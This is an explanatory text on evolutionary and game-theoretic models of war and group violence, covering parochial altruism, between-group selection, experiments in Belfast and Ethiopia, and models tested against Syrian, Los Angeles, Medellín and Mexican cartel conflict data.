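Threats and rewards explain why many people fight, but others volunteer when they would be safer at home. If those who hold back do better than the fighters beside them, the willingness to fight should gradually disappear from the group. Darwin suggested that it might persist because groups with many willing fighters may defeat groups with few. This is an example of between-group selection, in which traits spread because groups that have them displace or absorb other groups, or are copied by them.

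Suppose two neighbouring groups have 100 members each, with 80 fighters in one and 20 in the other, and fighters leave 10% fewer offspring than everyone else. In the next generation, the share of fighters falls from 80% to 78% in the first group and from 20% to 18% in the second. But if the first group also defeats the second and takes enough of its land to support 50 more people, leaving groups of 150 and 50, the share of fighters in the combined population rises from 50% to 63%, even though it fell within each group.

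Land for six people would have been enough to offset the fighters' disadvantage. But if the groups had started with 55 and 45 fighters, the first would have needed land for more than 52 people, over half its neighbours' territory. The process works only if groups differ, and migration makes them more alike.

### Altruists who are hostile to outsiders

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates a population of foragers in which both war and the willingness to fight can evolve. Each person inherits two traits, which determine whether they help their own group at a loss to themselves (altruism) and whether they are hostile to other groups (parochialism). The combination is called parochial altruism.

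| | Altruist | Non-altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial | helps the group, provokes conflict and fights | provokes conflict but does not fight |
| Tolerant | helps the group and trades with outsiders | trades with outsiders but does not help the group |

There are 20 groups of 26 adults, all of the same generation. In every generation, each group meets another. The probability that a meeting is peaceful is the share of tolerant people in one group times the share in the other. Even two groups that are each 85% tolerant therefore have a 28% chance of a hostile meeting. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, up to a total of 0.026, while parochials gain nothing.

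In the model, a hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, who do the fighting. Evenly matched groups therefore avoid war. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die, and the group with more fighters either wins or draws. If it wins, it also kills a fraction of the losing group's survivors equal to 2.5 times the difference in shares. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of the other are fighters, a fifth of hostile meetings lead to war, and a winning group kills half of the loser's survivors. The winners' children then fill the empty places in both groups.

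After these meetings, each altruist gives up 0.01 in payoff to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 group members share. The altruist's own share is less than 0.001. People have children in proportion to their payoffs, a quarter of the children move to another group, and 0.5% of children receive their traits at random.

Within any group, tolerant non-altruists do best. Parochial altruists miss out on trade, give up some of their own payoff to help others, and risk death in war. They also make victory more likely, but Choi and Bowles found that this gain is much smaller than the risk. Neither trait can spread on its own, because a group needs parochials to start wars and altruists to win them, and parochialism reduces trade even when it brings no conquests.

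Together, the two traits can keep each other common. The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two regimes.

| | Peaceful regime | Warlike regime |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochials | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochial altruists | 4% | about 67% |
| Hostile meetings | 24% | about 75% |

Chance events, such as who migrates and which groups meet, occasionally shift the population from one regime to the other. The change can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars are most frequent when parochial altruists make up between 40% and 70% of the population, because groups then differ most in strength. Above 70%, hostility is widespread but groups are often too evenly matched to fight.

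Killing more civilians on the losing side makes parochial altruists more common, because the winners' children take the victims' places. In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, a higher cost of defeat makes hawks rarer. As the death rate among fighters increases, the share of the population that dies in war rises at first, then falls because few parochial altruists are left to start wars.

### Starting wars and winning them

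In *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*, Lehmann and Feldman (2008) treat belligerence and bravery as separate inherited traits of men. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack, and bravery makes it more likely to win, whether it is attacking or defending.

Let N be the number of men in a group (with an equal number of women), m the probability that a young person moves to another group, a the probability that a group attacks, and w the attacker's probability of winning. G is the share of places in a defeated group that the winners take over, averaged across men and women. In large groups, belligerence spreads if its cost-to-benefit ratio is below

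2wG(1 − m)[1 + k(1 − m)²] / {N[1 − (1 − m)²(1 − k)]}, where k = 2awG(1 − G).

The cost is the reproductive success that a belligerent man gives up. The benefit is how much the group's probability of attacking would rise if all its men were belligerent. For bravery, the cost applies only in battle, the benefit is the increase in the probability of winning, and the formula starts with 4G instead of 2wG. The table shows the highest cost-to-benefit ratio at which each trait spreads when groups attack 20% of the time and win half their attacks.

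| Men per group | Migration | Places winners take | Belligerence | Bravery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | half | 0.081 | 0.325 |
| 50 | 10% | half | 0.041 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 25% | half | 0.017 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 10% | all | 0.095 | 0.379 |

Suppose universal belligerence would raise the attack rate by ten percentage points. In the second row, the trait can then spread only if it reduces a man's reproductive success by less than about 0.4%. Larger groups and more migration lower the limit for both traits, and greater spoils raise it.

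The limit for bravery is 2/w times the limit for belligerence, where w is the probability that attackers win. It is at least twice as high, and four times as high when attackers win half their battles. Belligerence is beneficial only if the attack succeeds, whereas bravery also protects the group when others attack it. Men could therefore evolve to fight hard but seldom start wars.

The spoils can be mates for the men or land for the women, and either alone is enough for costly hostility to spread. If only women gain, men benefit through their female relatives. A follow-up, *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (Lehmann, 2011), also considers the case where victorious groups grow larger instead of repopulating the land of the groups they defeat.

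Kinship matters more here than Choi and Bowles thought it did in their simulation. They argued that help to close relatives could not explain the result, because their groups were large and people migrated and paired up at random. Lehmann and Feldman reply that when most people stay where they were born, group members share enough ancestors that a fighter's relatives receive much of the benefit. If group members were unrelated, the limit for belligerence in the second row would fall from 0.041 to about 0.009.

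Their own result depends on fathers deciding how their sons behave. A father loses less than his son does when the son is sacrificed, so selection for bravery could be as little as half as strong if sons decided for themselves.

### Copying the victors

In these models, winners gain land or mates. But in a model by the mathematician Burton Simon and colleagues, war can spread even when winning brings no material gain, because defeated groups adopt the victors' culture (Sturtz 2019, *Imitation breeds war in new evolutionary theory*).

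Each group contains warriors, who fight but have few children, and shepherds, who have many children but cannot defend themselves. Parents pass on a tendency to produce one or the other. Groups differ in how readily they attack and how likely they are to impose their culture on defeated groups rather than wipe them out. Groups can die out from causes such as drought, and they split when they grow too large.

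Groups sometimes fought each other to extinction and sometimes settled into peace, depending on the starting conditions and which traits could evolve. When all the traits could evolve, groups became more belligerent, produced more warriors and increasingly imposed their culture on the defeated instead of killing them.

A much simpler version shows why imitation matters. Let b be the share of belligerent groups. Each of them attacks one randomly chosen group per period and beats a peaceful group with probability w. The loser adopts the winner's culture. Because belligerent groups support warriors, their risk of dying out is higher by e per period, and surviving groups of either kind split to fill the gaps. The share of belligerent groups then changes at the rate

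b(1 − b)(2w − 1 − e).

This formula doesn't include a prize for winning. If belligerent groups win 60% of their fights against peaceful ones, war spreads as long as their extra risk of dying out is below 20%. Once every group is belligerent, they all bear that risk and none has gained anything.

Now suppose that winners kill the losers and that any surviving group may fill the empty land. The last factor becomes −(1 − w) − e, which is negative unless attackers always win and run no extra risk. Killing a rival makes room for peaceful groups as well as belligerent ones, but only belligerent groups run the risks of attacking. Belligerence can spread again if the victors settle the land themselves, because this changes the share of belligerent groups in the same way as imitation.

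*Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports that about 10% of farming clans in New Guinea died out every 25 years, and that survivors of a defeated group may quickly join the victors. At that rate, extinction alone would spread a custom slowly. If only clans without the custom died out, and the remaining clans filled the gaps in proportion to their numbers, the custom would take about 1,000 years to spread from a tenth of clans to nine tenths. Imitation can be faster because a clan can change its customs without dying out.

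### When groups' success outweighs individuals' losses

Fighting for one's group can spread only if the group's success, whether in winning land or converts, outweighs what fighters lose within their own group. Alexiou and Cooney (2024), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, calculate how much competition between groups this takes. In their model, individuals either cooperate, for example by fighting for their group, or defect by leaving the risk to others. If they play a prisoner's dilemma, defectors spread within every mixed group. Groups also compete in pairs, and each winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself.

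Let λ be the rate of contests between groups relative to the strength of selection within them. Let π be a defector's advantage in a group made up almost entirely of cooperators, and P the probability that a group of only cooperators beats a group of only defectors. Cooperation survives if

λ > θπ/(2P − 1).

The number θ reflects how rare almost fully cooperative groups are at the start. If every mixture is equally common, a tenth of groups are more than 90% cooperators and θ is 1. If only a hundredth of groups are that cooperative and still more cooperative groups are rarer in the same way, θ is 2 and the threshold doubles. Almost fully cooperative groups matter most because defectors take over the other groups sooner.

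| Chance that all cooperators beat all defectors | Threshold for λ (π = 1, θ = 1) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5 |
| 75% | 2 |
| 90% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

Alexiou and Cooney prove that defectors take over below this threshold if no other pairing of groups is more one-sided than a group of all cooperators against a group of all defectors. They conjecture that the threshold applies more generally, and their simulations support this. The model has no migration between groups, so the competition needed in reality is probably stronger.

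Even very strong competition does not produce the best possible groups. When θ is 1 and λ is above the threshold, a group drawn from the lasting population has an average probability of 1/2 − π/(2λ) of beating a fully cooperative group. With π = 1, this is 25% when λ is 2 and 45% when λ is 10, and it never exceeds 50%. The 50% limit holds even if a mixed group, such as warriors and shepherds, would usually beat a group of only warriors.

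This requirement doesn't apply if cooperation is already stable within a group, as in a stag hunt. Any amount of competition between groups then eventually makes everyone cooperate, provided that fully cooperative groups are the most successful. Leaders' rewards and threats can create this situation. If a group of fighters punishes those who stay at home so severely that members do better by fighting, the custom of fighting can spread by conquest or imitation even if wars are rare.

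### Do altruism and hostility go together?

*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) measured altruism and parochialism separately in five studies with 1,121 people. For altruism, participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group. For parochialism, they divided it between a member of their own group and an outsider, with none for themselves. Earlier studies had compared how much of their own money people gave to each group, which made selfish people look unbiased because they gave little to either.

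Among German students, German football fans and Americans, people who were more generous to their own group also tended to be fairer to outsiders, contrary to what the theory might suggest. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.62. Across all the measurements, 43% were generous and treated both groups alike, while 14% were generous and mildly favoured their own group. The most common type therefore resembled the tolerant altruist, who is rare in both of Choi and Bowles's regimes. However, sharing a small sum is a weak test of the theory's form of altruism, which involves risking death.

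Altruism and parochialism both helped to predict hostile behaviour in a study of 193 supporters of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. Supporters could pay to help their own side and harm the other. The more altruistic and the more parochial they were, the more they paid. The two traits, together with age and gender, explained 12% of the variation.

Another study gave 425 American Democrats and Republicans a third option of helping their own side without harming the other. Altruists who were less parochial tended to choose it. After accounting for other factors, the traits explained 21% of the variation in peaceful help but only 4% in harmful spending.

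Choi and Bowles's model also predicts that conflict makes both altruism and parochialism more common. Böhm and colleagues tested this among the Nyangatom in Ethiopia, comparing 61 people living near hostile neighbours with 50 living several days' walk away. In the border area, 54% had been involved in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16% in the interior. People near the border were more altruistic, by 0.4 standard deviations, but no more parochial. However, 100 of the 111 participants fell into the same category of mild parochialism, and those in the interior may have felt the conflict just as strongly.

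By contrast, 236 Americans in one study were slightly more parochial (0.14 standard deviations) when dividing money between the two groups they saw as most in conflict than between the two they saw as least in conflict, but they were no more altruistic. So the same person can be hostile to one group and fair to another, whereas a parochial individual in the 2007 model is hostile to all outsiders.

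### Donations and lost letters in Belfast

Tests outside the laboratory give the theory less support. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, studied Catholics and Protestants in Belfast. Conflict between the two groups had killed more than 3,000 people across Northern Ireland since the 1960s. They paid residents £5 to answer a survey, then invited 466 of them to donate some of the money. Each person was offered only one recipient, either a Catholic school, a Protestant school or a neutral charity. Silva and Mace also left stamped letters addressed to fictional charities on pavements and analysed how many of 832 arrived.

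| Recipient | People who donated | Letters returned |
|---|---|---|
| Own religious group | 76.1% | 62.5% |
| Neutral charity | 76.6% | 65.3% |
| Other religious group | 51.5% | 53.3% |

People favoured their own group over the other, but they treated their own group no better than a neutral charity. Those who felt most threatened by the other group had a 20% chance of donating to its school, compared with 64% for those who felt least threatened. Letters addressed to the other group had a 30% chance of being returned in the most threatened neighbourhoods and a 70% chance in the least threatened.

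Silva and Mace found no evidence that threat affected the help people gave their own group. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but they show no sign of the strong increase one would expect from the theory.

Riots then let the researchers follow changes over time. In December 2012, the city council restricted flying the British flag at City Hall, and months of violence followed. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, report 228 donation trials in two neighbourhoods: 49 before the riots, 77 during them and 102 afterwards. Average donations fell by £1.03 during the riots. Donations to people's own group fell by £1.23, although the 95% confidence interval ranged from a fall of £2.58 to a rise of 11p. They rose by £1.04 after the riots.

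This counts against the idea that danger automatically makes people more generous to their own group. But the trials during the riots took place in January and the others in late spring, so people may have had less money to spare during the riots because Christmas had just passed. Donations to a primary school are also unlikely to affect the outcome of a riot, and Silva and Mace suggest that greater cohesion may bring no advantage in disputes over schools, housing and flags.

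Experiments in other countries have linked exposure to war with greater generosity. In Burundi, for example, people who had suffered more in the conflict between Hutus and Tutsis were more likely to give money to an anonymous member of their community. Silva and Mace point out that such studies often don't distinguish between helping one's own group and helping anyone, a distinction the theory depends on.

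### What chimpanzees add

After the Ngogo chimpanzees took their neighbours' land, births and infant survival rose, which is the kind of group benefit that the models need.

It is less clear that the attackers make a sacrifice. Chimpanzee raiders usually outnumber their victims and risk little, and the males who take part may father some of the extra infants. If their gains exceed their risks, between-group selection is not needed to explain the raids. To test for altruism, researchers would have to compare the lifetime reproduction of males who join raids with that of males from the same community who don't.

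The later split at Ngogo, after which one half of the chimpanzee community attacked the other, also shows how quickly hostility can develop between former companions. Few genetic differences could have built up between the halves in that time. The chimpanzees' hostility to outsiders, whatever its cause, was not new, but they suddenly began treating former companions as outsiders.

### How common was war among early humans?

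The genetic version of the theory depends on how often early human groups fought and how many people died. In Choi and Bowles's warlike regime, war kills 3.6% of the population each generation. They cite archaeological and ethnographic evidence for a rate more than three times as high. They also suggest that the unstable climate between about 125,000 and 10,000 years ago made war more likely, because natural disasters and periodic shortages are the strongest known correlates of war among foragers.

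*Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* likewise states that war was common long before farming, and De Dreu and Triki describe conflict between groups as a constant of human history, though they note that others disagree. In *Parochial Altruism*, Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) call the evidence on the frequency, brutality and structure of ancestral conflicts mixed. They cite, among other work, a 2013 study in which Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg argued that most killings among mobile foragers arose from personal disputes rather than war.

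A murder over a personal quarrel does not let one group replace another, so counting all violent deaths would overstate between-group selection. The New Guinea figures do cover the disappearance of whole groups, but those clans were farmers, and their wars may have differed from those of mobile foragers with no fields to defend.

Choi and Bowles's result could still hold if the true death rate were only a third of their estimate. It would be more doubtful if wars seldom destroyed a large part of the losing group, or if people moved between groups more often than Choi and Bowles assumed. Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now find the genetic interpretation implausible. They consider the cultural interpretation, in which preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations, still open.

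### What peace requires

In Choi and Bowles's model, tolerant people benefit from peaceful meetings, but groups cannot restrain their hostile members. The anthropologist Luke Glowacki considers both the benefits of peace and the ability to restrain hostile members to be conditions for peace between small societies. Exchanging goods, materials and ideas with other groups gives people a reason to want peace. A group must also be able to stop members who would gain from raiding, because a few of them can start a war that most people do not want.

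Suppose that peace is worth 1 per season to each member of a group of 50, through trade and safety. A young man can gain 6 in livestock and status from a raid, but the raid ends the peace for four seasons. He gains 2 overall, while the other 49 members lose 196 between them. More trade could deter him by raising the value of peace above 1.5 per season. The group could also deter him with a penalty above 2 if it always catches raiders, or above 4 if it catches half of them.

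Peace is fragile without such control, even if nearly everyone wants it. If each side has 50 men and each man independently has a 1% chance of raiding in a given year, the chance of a year without a raid is only 37%. Reducing each man's chance to 0.1% raises the chance of a peaceful year to 90%. One side cannot achieve this alone, because even if it stops all its own raids, the chance rises only to about 60% while the other side's men remain at 1%.

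Glowacki argues that cooperation between human groups goes back at least 300,000 years, but that the conditions for peace emerged only within the last 100,000 years and probably coexisted with intermittent violence. He also points out that what makes peace possible can make war more destructive, because a society with enough authority to keep its young men from raiding can also send them all to war at once.

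## Tests against civil war, gang and crowd violence

Records of real violence usually show who attacked, where and when, but seldom what each side gained or lost, or when it held back. The hawk-dove game and related games depend on both kinds of missing information. Researchers who compare these games with wars and gang feuds therefore either infer strategies from attacks or test something easier to observe, such as where the attacks happen.

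### Reading strategies from attacks in Syria

Macmillan-Scott, Ünver and Musolesi (2024), in *Game-theoretic agent-based modelling of micro-level conflict*, worked backwards from attacks in the war between ISIS and Kurdish forces in northern Syria from 2017 to 2019. From a database compiled largely from news reports, they chose the 13 places with at least 50 recorded events. Raqqa had 1,314 and Basira had 50. They analysed each place separately in three-month segments, although the quieter places had too few events in some segments.

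Their model is a repeated game in which each side either attacks or does nothing in every round. They collected strategies such as tit-for-tat from Axelrod's tournaments and later work, simulated each one against all the others, and recorded the order of attacks that each pair produced. For example, if one side always attacks and the other attacks every fourth round, the first side makes four attacks for each one by the second. They then wrote the real attacks in each place as a string of letters, with a different letter for each side, and counted how often each pattern appeared.

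Most of the violence was one-sided, and immediate retaliation was rare. In Al Bukamal, unanswered Kurdish attacks made up at least 83% of the patterns in each period. Basira was an exception, with four ISIS attacks for every Kurdish one.

However, one-sided runs would be common even if neither side followed a strategy, because ISIS started only 12.4% of the recorded battles. If the battles had come in random order, about 67% of sequences of three consecutive battles would have consisted entirely of Kurdish attacks. A better test of retaliation would check whether ISIS was more likely than usual to attack just after a Kurdish attack. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues conclude that each side's share of the attacks is a better guide to changes in the war than the patterns are.

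Attacks followed the front line. As Kurdish forces advanced along the Euphrates in 2018, attacks surged in Hajin, then in Shafa, and then in Sosa and Bahguz around the end of the year. In Raqqa, the pattern reversed after the battle for the city ended in October 2017. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the attacks with maps and judged that changes in territorial control explained more than place or date did.

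This is plausible but hard to establish from one war. Kurdish forces gained ground fairly steadily, so the effects of control are hard to separate from those of other changes over time. Towns also change hands because someone attacks them, so a surge of attacks may cause a change in control rather than result from it. ISIS's share of attacks rose as it lost territory, but part of the rise may come from better reporting, since observers can work more freely in places that ISIS no longer holds.

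### Why the record does not reveal the strategy

Several pairs of strategies can produce the same sequence of attacks. If two sides take turns attacking, for example, one may be playing tit-for-tat against an opponent that attacks every second round. Both may be playing tit-for-tat after a single mistake, as in the feuds described earlier. Or each may be following a fixed timetable regardless of the other.

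The database makes this worse because it leaves out restraint. For example, a strategy called tit for two tats retaliates only after two attacks in a row, so an opponent that attacks every other round will never trigger retaliation.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Attacks on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurdish forces | hold | attack | hold | attack | hold | attack | 3 |
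| ISIS, playing tit for two tats | hold | hold | hold | hold | hold | hold | 0 |

With the pauses removed, the record shows three Kurdish attacks and no reply, whether ISIS never retaliates or retaliates only when attacks come close together. Faster attacks would provoke ISIS only in the second case. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues list six strategies that could explain unanswered attacks, five of which depend on the opponent's actions.

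A group with no recorded attacks may still be playing hawk, because the method counts only who started each event. The database defines a battle as a violent clash between two armed groups, so the defenders are fighting too. ISIS, for example, held out in Raqqa for more than four months. This makes it a hawk in the hawk-dove game, since a dove would have yielded the city. The game between attackers and defenders would suit such a siege better.

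The Syrian study describes the war as a repeated game but does not test evolutionary dynamics. It has two players instead of a population, and it does not measure payoffs or track whether strategies with higher payoffs became more common. Researchers could test evolutionary dynamics by treating the units on each side as the population and checking whether they copied the tactics of units that had done well.

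### Where Los Angeles gangs fight

In Los Angeles, Brantingham, Tita and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecology of Gang Territorial Boundaries*, predicted the location of violence without inferring anyone's strategy. They adapted the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, which ecologists use to model species that compete for the same resources. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of activity by two gangs at a particular spot. Apart from activity that spreads in from nearby streets or dies away, the first gang's activity changes at the rate

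dx₁/dt = rx₁[1 − (x₁ + αx₂)/K],

where r is the rate of growth and K is the most activity that the spot can support. The number α measures how much a rival's activity holds a gang back, compared with the same amount of the gang's own activity. If α is 1 or less, two equal gangs end up sharing every street. If α is more than 1, each takes its own territory, with a narrow zone of overlap between them.

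These equations are closely related to the replicator dynamics. Let p be the first gang's share of all activity at the spot, and X the total. If both gangs have the same r, α and K, and no activity spreads in from elsewhere, then

dp/dt = r(α − 1)(X/K)p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

When α is above 1, whichever gang has more than half of the activity takes over the spot, as in a stag hunt with a tipping point of one half. When α is below 1, each gang's share moves towards one half, as in a hawk-dove game where V is half of C. More generally, a change of variables turns Lotka–Volterra equations for n competitors into replicator equations with n + 1 strategies.

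However, the competing "strategies" in this equation are the gangs. A rise in p means that one gang is displacing the other from a street, though its members may be fighting no more often than before. Evidence for the competition equations therefore does not support the hawk-dove payoffs.

The model predicts that two equally matched gangs will clash mostly along a line midway between their usual hangouts. It also predicts that the distribution of clashes around that line will have a sharper peak and more distant outliers than a bell curve. Brantingham and colleagues tested this on 13 gangs in Hollenbeck, a police division in eastern Los Angeles. Between November 1999 and September 2002, police recorded 563 violent crimes involving these gangs as attackers or victims, but identified both gangs in fewer than half of the cases.

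Those cases fitted both predictions. For attackers, the median crime took place 89 metres into the rival's half, and for victims it was 40 metres into their own half. Neither distance differed significantly from zero. The distributions had the expected peak and outliers, and the best estimates of α were 1.14 for attackers and 1.15 for victims. At these values, a rival's activity would hold a gang back only about 15% more than its own activity does.

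Most of these crimes involved two of the 13 gangs and so entered the estimates for both attackers and victims. The similarity of those estimates therefore does not show that the rivalries were balanced. A simpler process could also produce the clustering. If gang members become rarer with distance from their hangout, following a bell curve, chance meetings between two such gangs will be most common midway between their hangouts. If some gangs also roam more widely than others, combining all the pairs will give a sharp peak with distant outliers, as well. Brantingham and colleagues accept that other processes may explain the pattern.

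Violence inside gangs is a bigger problem for the model. It assumes that violence is proportional to competition, and with α so close to 1, a gang's members compete with each other almost as strongly as with rivals. Violence within gangs should then be about as common as violence between them, or more common. Police recorded only a handful of cases within gangs, which the researchers left out. Some may have gone unreported, but the difference is so large that competition probably leads to violence much less often within a gang than between gangs.

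The model also implies that policing that weakens gang rivalry could increase the total number of clashes, even if each encounter becomes less dangerous, because stronger rivalry keeps gangs out of each other's territory. This resembles the hawk-dove result that more harmful fights can reduce total damage. Testing the policing prediction would require comparing violence before and after such interventions, which the 2012 study did not do.

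### Frequent attackers may be weak

Counting attacks does not show which gang is dominant either. From 1990 to 2012, police recorded 395 killings among Hollenbeck's 31 gangs. The size of a gang's territory accounted for 26% of the variation in how many killings targeted it, and only 11% of the variation in how many it committed.

One possible reason comes from a model that the ecologist David Tilman devised for plants. Suppose a stronger gang can always drive a weaker one off a street corner. The weaker gang can still survive if it moves into vacant corners quickly enough. If the stronger gang holds half of all corners, and both gangs abandon corners at the same rate, the weaker gang must spread more than twice as fast as the stronger one. It then runs into occupied corners more often, so it starts more than twice as many clashes as its rival, even though it loses them all.

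The Hollenbeck killings only partly support this model. Its predictions were wrong by at least five killings for 13 of the 31 gangs. Nobody had measured how fast the gangs spread or which gangs could displace which others, so thousands of possible rankings had to be simulated.

### Reprisal or a change in the background?

*Gang Rivalry Dynamics via Coupled Point Process Networks* (Short, Mohler and colleagues, 2014) models the timing of attacks between Hollenbeck's gangs rather than their location. In the model, each gang attacks every other gang unprovoked at a low, constant rate. When gang A attacks gang B, B's rate of attacks on A jumps and then gradually returns to normal. An attack by a third gang distracts B and makes it less likely to retaliate against A.

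They first fitted this model to 349 crimes among 33 gangs. They estimated that each pair of gangs had roughly one unprovoked attack per 10,000 days. After an attack, the rate of attacks rose about thirtyfold, and half of this increase disappeared after about 140 days. If third gangs have little effect, each attack would provoke an average of 0.73 direct replies, and a chain of attack and reprisal would last an average of 3.6 attacks.

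But this version predicted far too few crimes in the first 300 days, so the researchers rejected it. They then allowed the rate of unprovoked attacks to drop partway through the period, removed seven gangs with hardly any recorded crimes, and divided the rest into four networks of rivals. The new version fitted the data reasonably well, and better than a model with constant rates. In this version, an attack raised the rate of retaliation by no more than about five times.

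The change shows how easily other patterns in the data can be counted as retaliation. Violence that is high for a year and then falls will look clustered even if nobody retaliates. The first version also treated all 33 gangs as equally hostile to each other, although many had no quarrel. Under that assumption, the first attack between two gangs seems to make further attacks much more likely, when it may only show that they were already enemies. The second version reduces both problems, but it still treats all the gangs in a network as equally hostile, and the researchers chose the date of the drop after looking at the data.

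The remaining evidence favours some retaliation but gives little indication of how long feuds last. Estimates for the four networks range from 0.35 to 0.95 replies per attack, which would mean average chains of 1.5 to 20 attacks. Short and colleagues warn that many of their estimates are very uncertain.

In simulations where police suppressed the most violent of seven gangs, its former rival turned on other gangs and total violence rose. Violence fell when police kept switching their attention to whichever gang was most violent. These results depend on the assumption that retaliating against one enemy distracts a gang from its other enemies, which is one of the effects estimated least precisely from the data.

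### Gangs in Medellín and cartels in Mexico

A model of gang rivalries in Medellín, Colombia, was less successful. *Gang Confrontation* (Botero, Guo and colleagues, 2019) used the accounts of former paramilitary members to reconstruct conflicts in six periods between 1995 and 2014. It identified 671 gangs but found information on only 317. Most of the recorded conflicts were between gangs near each other, which suggests that territory mattered there too.

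Their model predicts which pairs of gangs are enemies from the distance between them and how many enemies each has. Although it has "Lotka–Volterra" in its name, it does not follow the growth and competition of gangs over time, as the Los Angeles equations do. The researchers gave it each gang's true number of enemies and the true number of conflicts in the city, but its networks still had a mismatch of about 0.5 with the real ones, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no conflicts in common.

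Botero and colleagues suggest that the data were too sparse or that the conflict changed too quickly for the model. Medellín's gangs also fought on behalf of larger organisations. The researchers recorded eight reasons for conflict, including loyalty to such an organisation, territory, drugs and personal disputes. When a paramilitary group takes over a district, gangs on opposite sides of it can become enemies without any change in what either gains from the other's territory.

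Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing Cartel Recruitment Is the Only Way to Lower Violence in Mexico*, used a different kind of competition equation to ask why 150 cartels keep fighting despite heavy losses. Their estimates suggest that in 2021 the cartels lost about 6,500 members to killings and 5,700 to arrest, but recruited 19,300. Total membership grew from about 115,000 in 2012 to 175,000 in 2022. These figures fit the earlier point that deaths do not reduce the share of hawks if a gang replaces every dead gunman with another.

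The estimates rest on rough assumptions, for example that cartel members make up 10% of the country's murdered and missing people and 5% of the people it imprisons. The model also fixes the recruitment rate, so people do not become less willing to join as the work becomes more dangerous. It can therefore show that recruitment replaces the losses, but not whether recruits respond to what cartel members earn and risk.

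Its forecasts are also less one-sided than its title, since both more arrests and less recruitment would save lives compared with no change in policy. If trends continued, weekly deaths from cartel conflict would be 40% higher in 2027 than in 2022. Doubling arrests would limit the increase to 8%, while halving recruitment would cut deaths by 25%.

### Simulated clashes between police and activists

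Fighters in these models cannot change their behaviour in response to payoffs. Li, Lv and colleagues (2019) include such changes in *ACSEE*, a crowd simulation. Police and activists move around a grid, with civilians between them. Police can either pursue activists, or avoid large groups and protect civilians. Activists can revolt or withdraw. The payoffs depend on which side is stronger nearby, and the table lists the police's payoff first.

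| Stronger side | Both hold back | Only activists attack | Only police attack | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 1, 4 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| Activists | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Neither | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the police are stronger, they do better by attacking no matter what the activists do, and the activists do better by holding back. When the activists are stronger, the roles are reversed. When the sides are equal, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

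Each side's strength depends on its members' emotions as well as their number. A person's emotion is a number between −1 and 1, where police with high morale are close to 1 and aggressive activists are close to −1. It changes with the emotions of people nearby and with the person's own recent payoffs. Someone with emotion e has a "deterrent force" of sin(|e| × 90°), and each side's strength is the sum of these forces. A police officer at 0.9 has about as much deterrent force as six activists at −0.1. Activists and civilians can also switch roles if their emotions change enough.

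Each simulated police officer and activist has a rule for what to do when their side is stronger, weaker or equal. After each round, the program compares the payoffs from attacking and holding back, keeps the better choice and passes it on. Strategies spread similarly in evolutionary game theory, although the simulated officers and activists also respond to their own results instead of only copying others.

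In the simulations, people on the stronger side attacked more often and people on the weaker side held back more often, as expected, because the payoffs already make those the best choices. The effects of emotion are less obvious. In one comparison, 40 police officers defeated 50 activists when emotions could spread, but lost when everyone had the same deterrent force. The police had started with stronger emotions, so the model depends heavily on morale, which the researchers had to set by hand.

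Li and colleagues compared their simulation with video of five real confrontations, measuring how closely it matched the crowd's main paths, direction of movement and distances between groups. It did better than two earlier simulations on every measure in all five scenes, although the improvement in the paths was sometimes tiny. Thirty-nine viewers also rated how similar the simulated movements looked to the real ones, giving the new simulation an average of 3.7 out of 5, against 3.3 and 2.6 for the earlier two.

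These comparisons test how crowds move, and the videos contain no information about payoffs. The researchers also chose the starting numbers and emotions to suit each video, and adjusted the settings so that nobody would be subdued, because nobody was subdued in the real scenes. Viewers scored the simulation 3.7 with emotion and 2.9 without it, so emotion seems to make the movement more realistic. To test whether the game also makes it more realistic, the researchers would have needed to keep the emotions and replace the payoffs with random ones.

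### Separating payoffs from orders, plans and contagion

A burst of attacks can occur because attacking benefits the attackers, but also because commanders ordered it, because the attackers planned it months earlier, or because violence spreads from one group to another whether or not it succeeds. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after attacks succeed or fail.

| What drives the attacks | After a unit's attack fails | After a neighbouring unit's attack succeeds | When commanders change their orders |
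|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | the unit attacks less | other units attack more | little change unless payoffs change too |
| Orders | no change | no change | all units under that command change together |
| A fixed plan | no change | no change | no change until the plan ends |
| Simple contagion | the unit attacks more | other units attack more, as they would after a failure | no immediate change |

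Testing the table's predictions would require a record of each side's opportunities to attack, including those it passed up. It would also require data on the gains and losses from each attack, and some evidence of who heard about them. Existing databases mostly record the attacks and sometimes the deaths.

To test whether success makes a gang more likely to attack again, researchers should compare attacks whose outcomes depended partly on luck, such as whether a bullet hit its target or a gun jammed. If gangs attack again more often after a lucky success than after an unlucky failure, the payoff probably influenced them. Comparing all successful attacks with all failed ones is not enough, because strong gangs choose easier targets and would probably attack again anyway. Researchers should analyze the victims' response separately, because a death may discourage other attackers while making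 the victim's friends more likely to retaliate.

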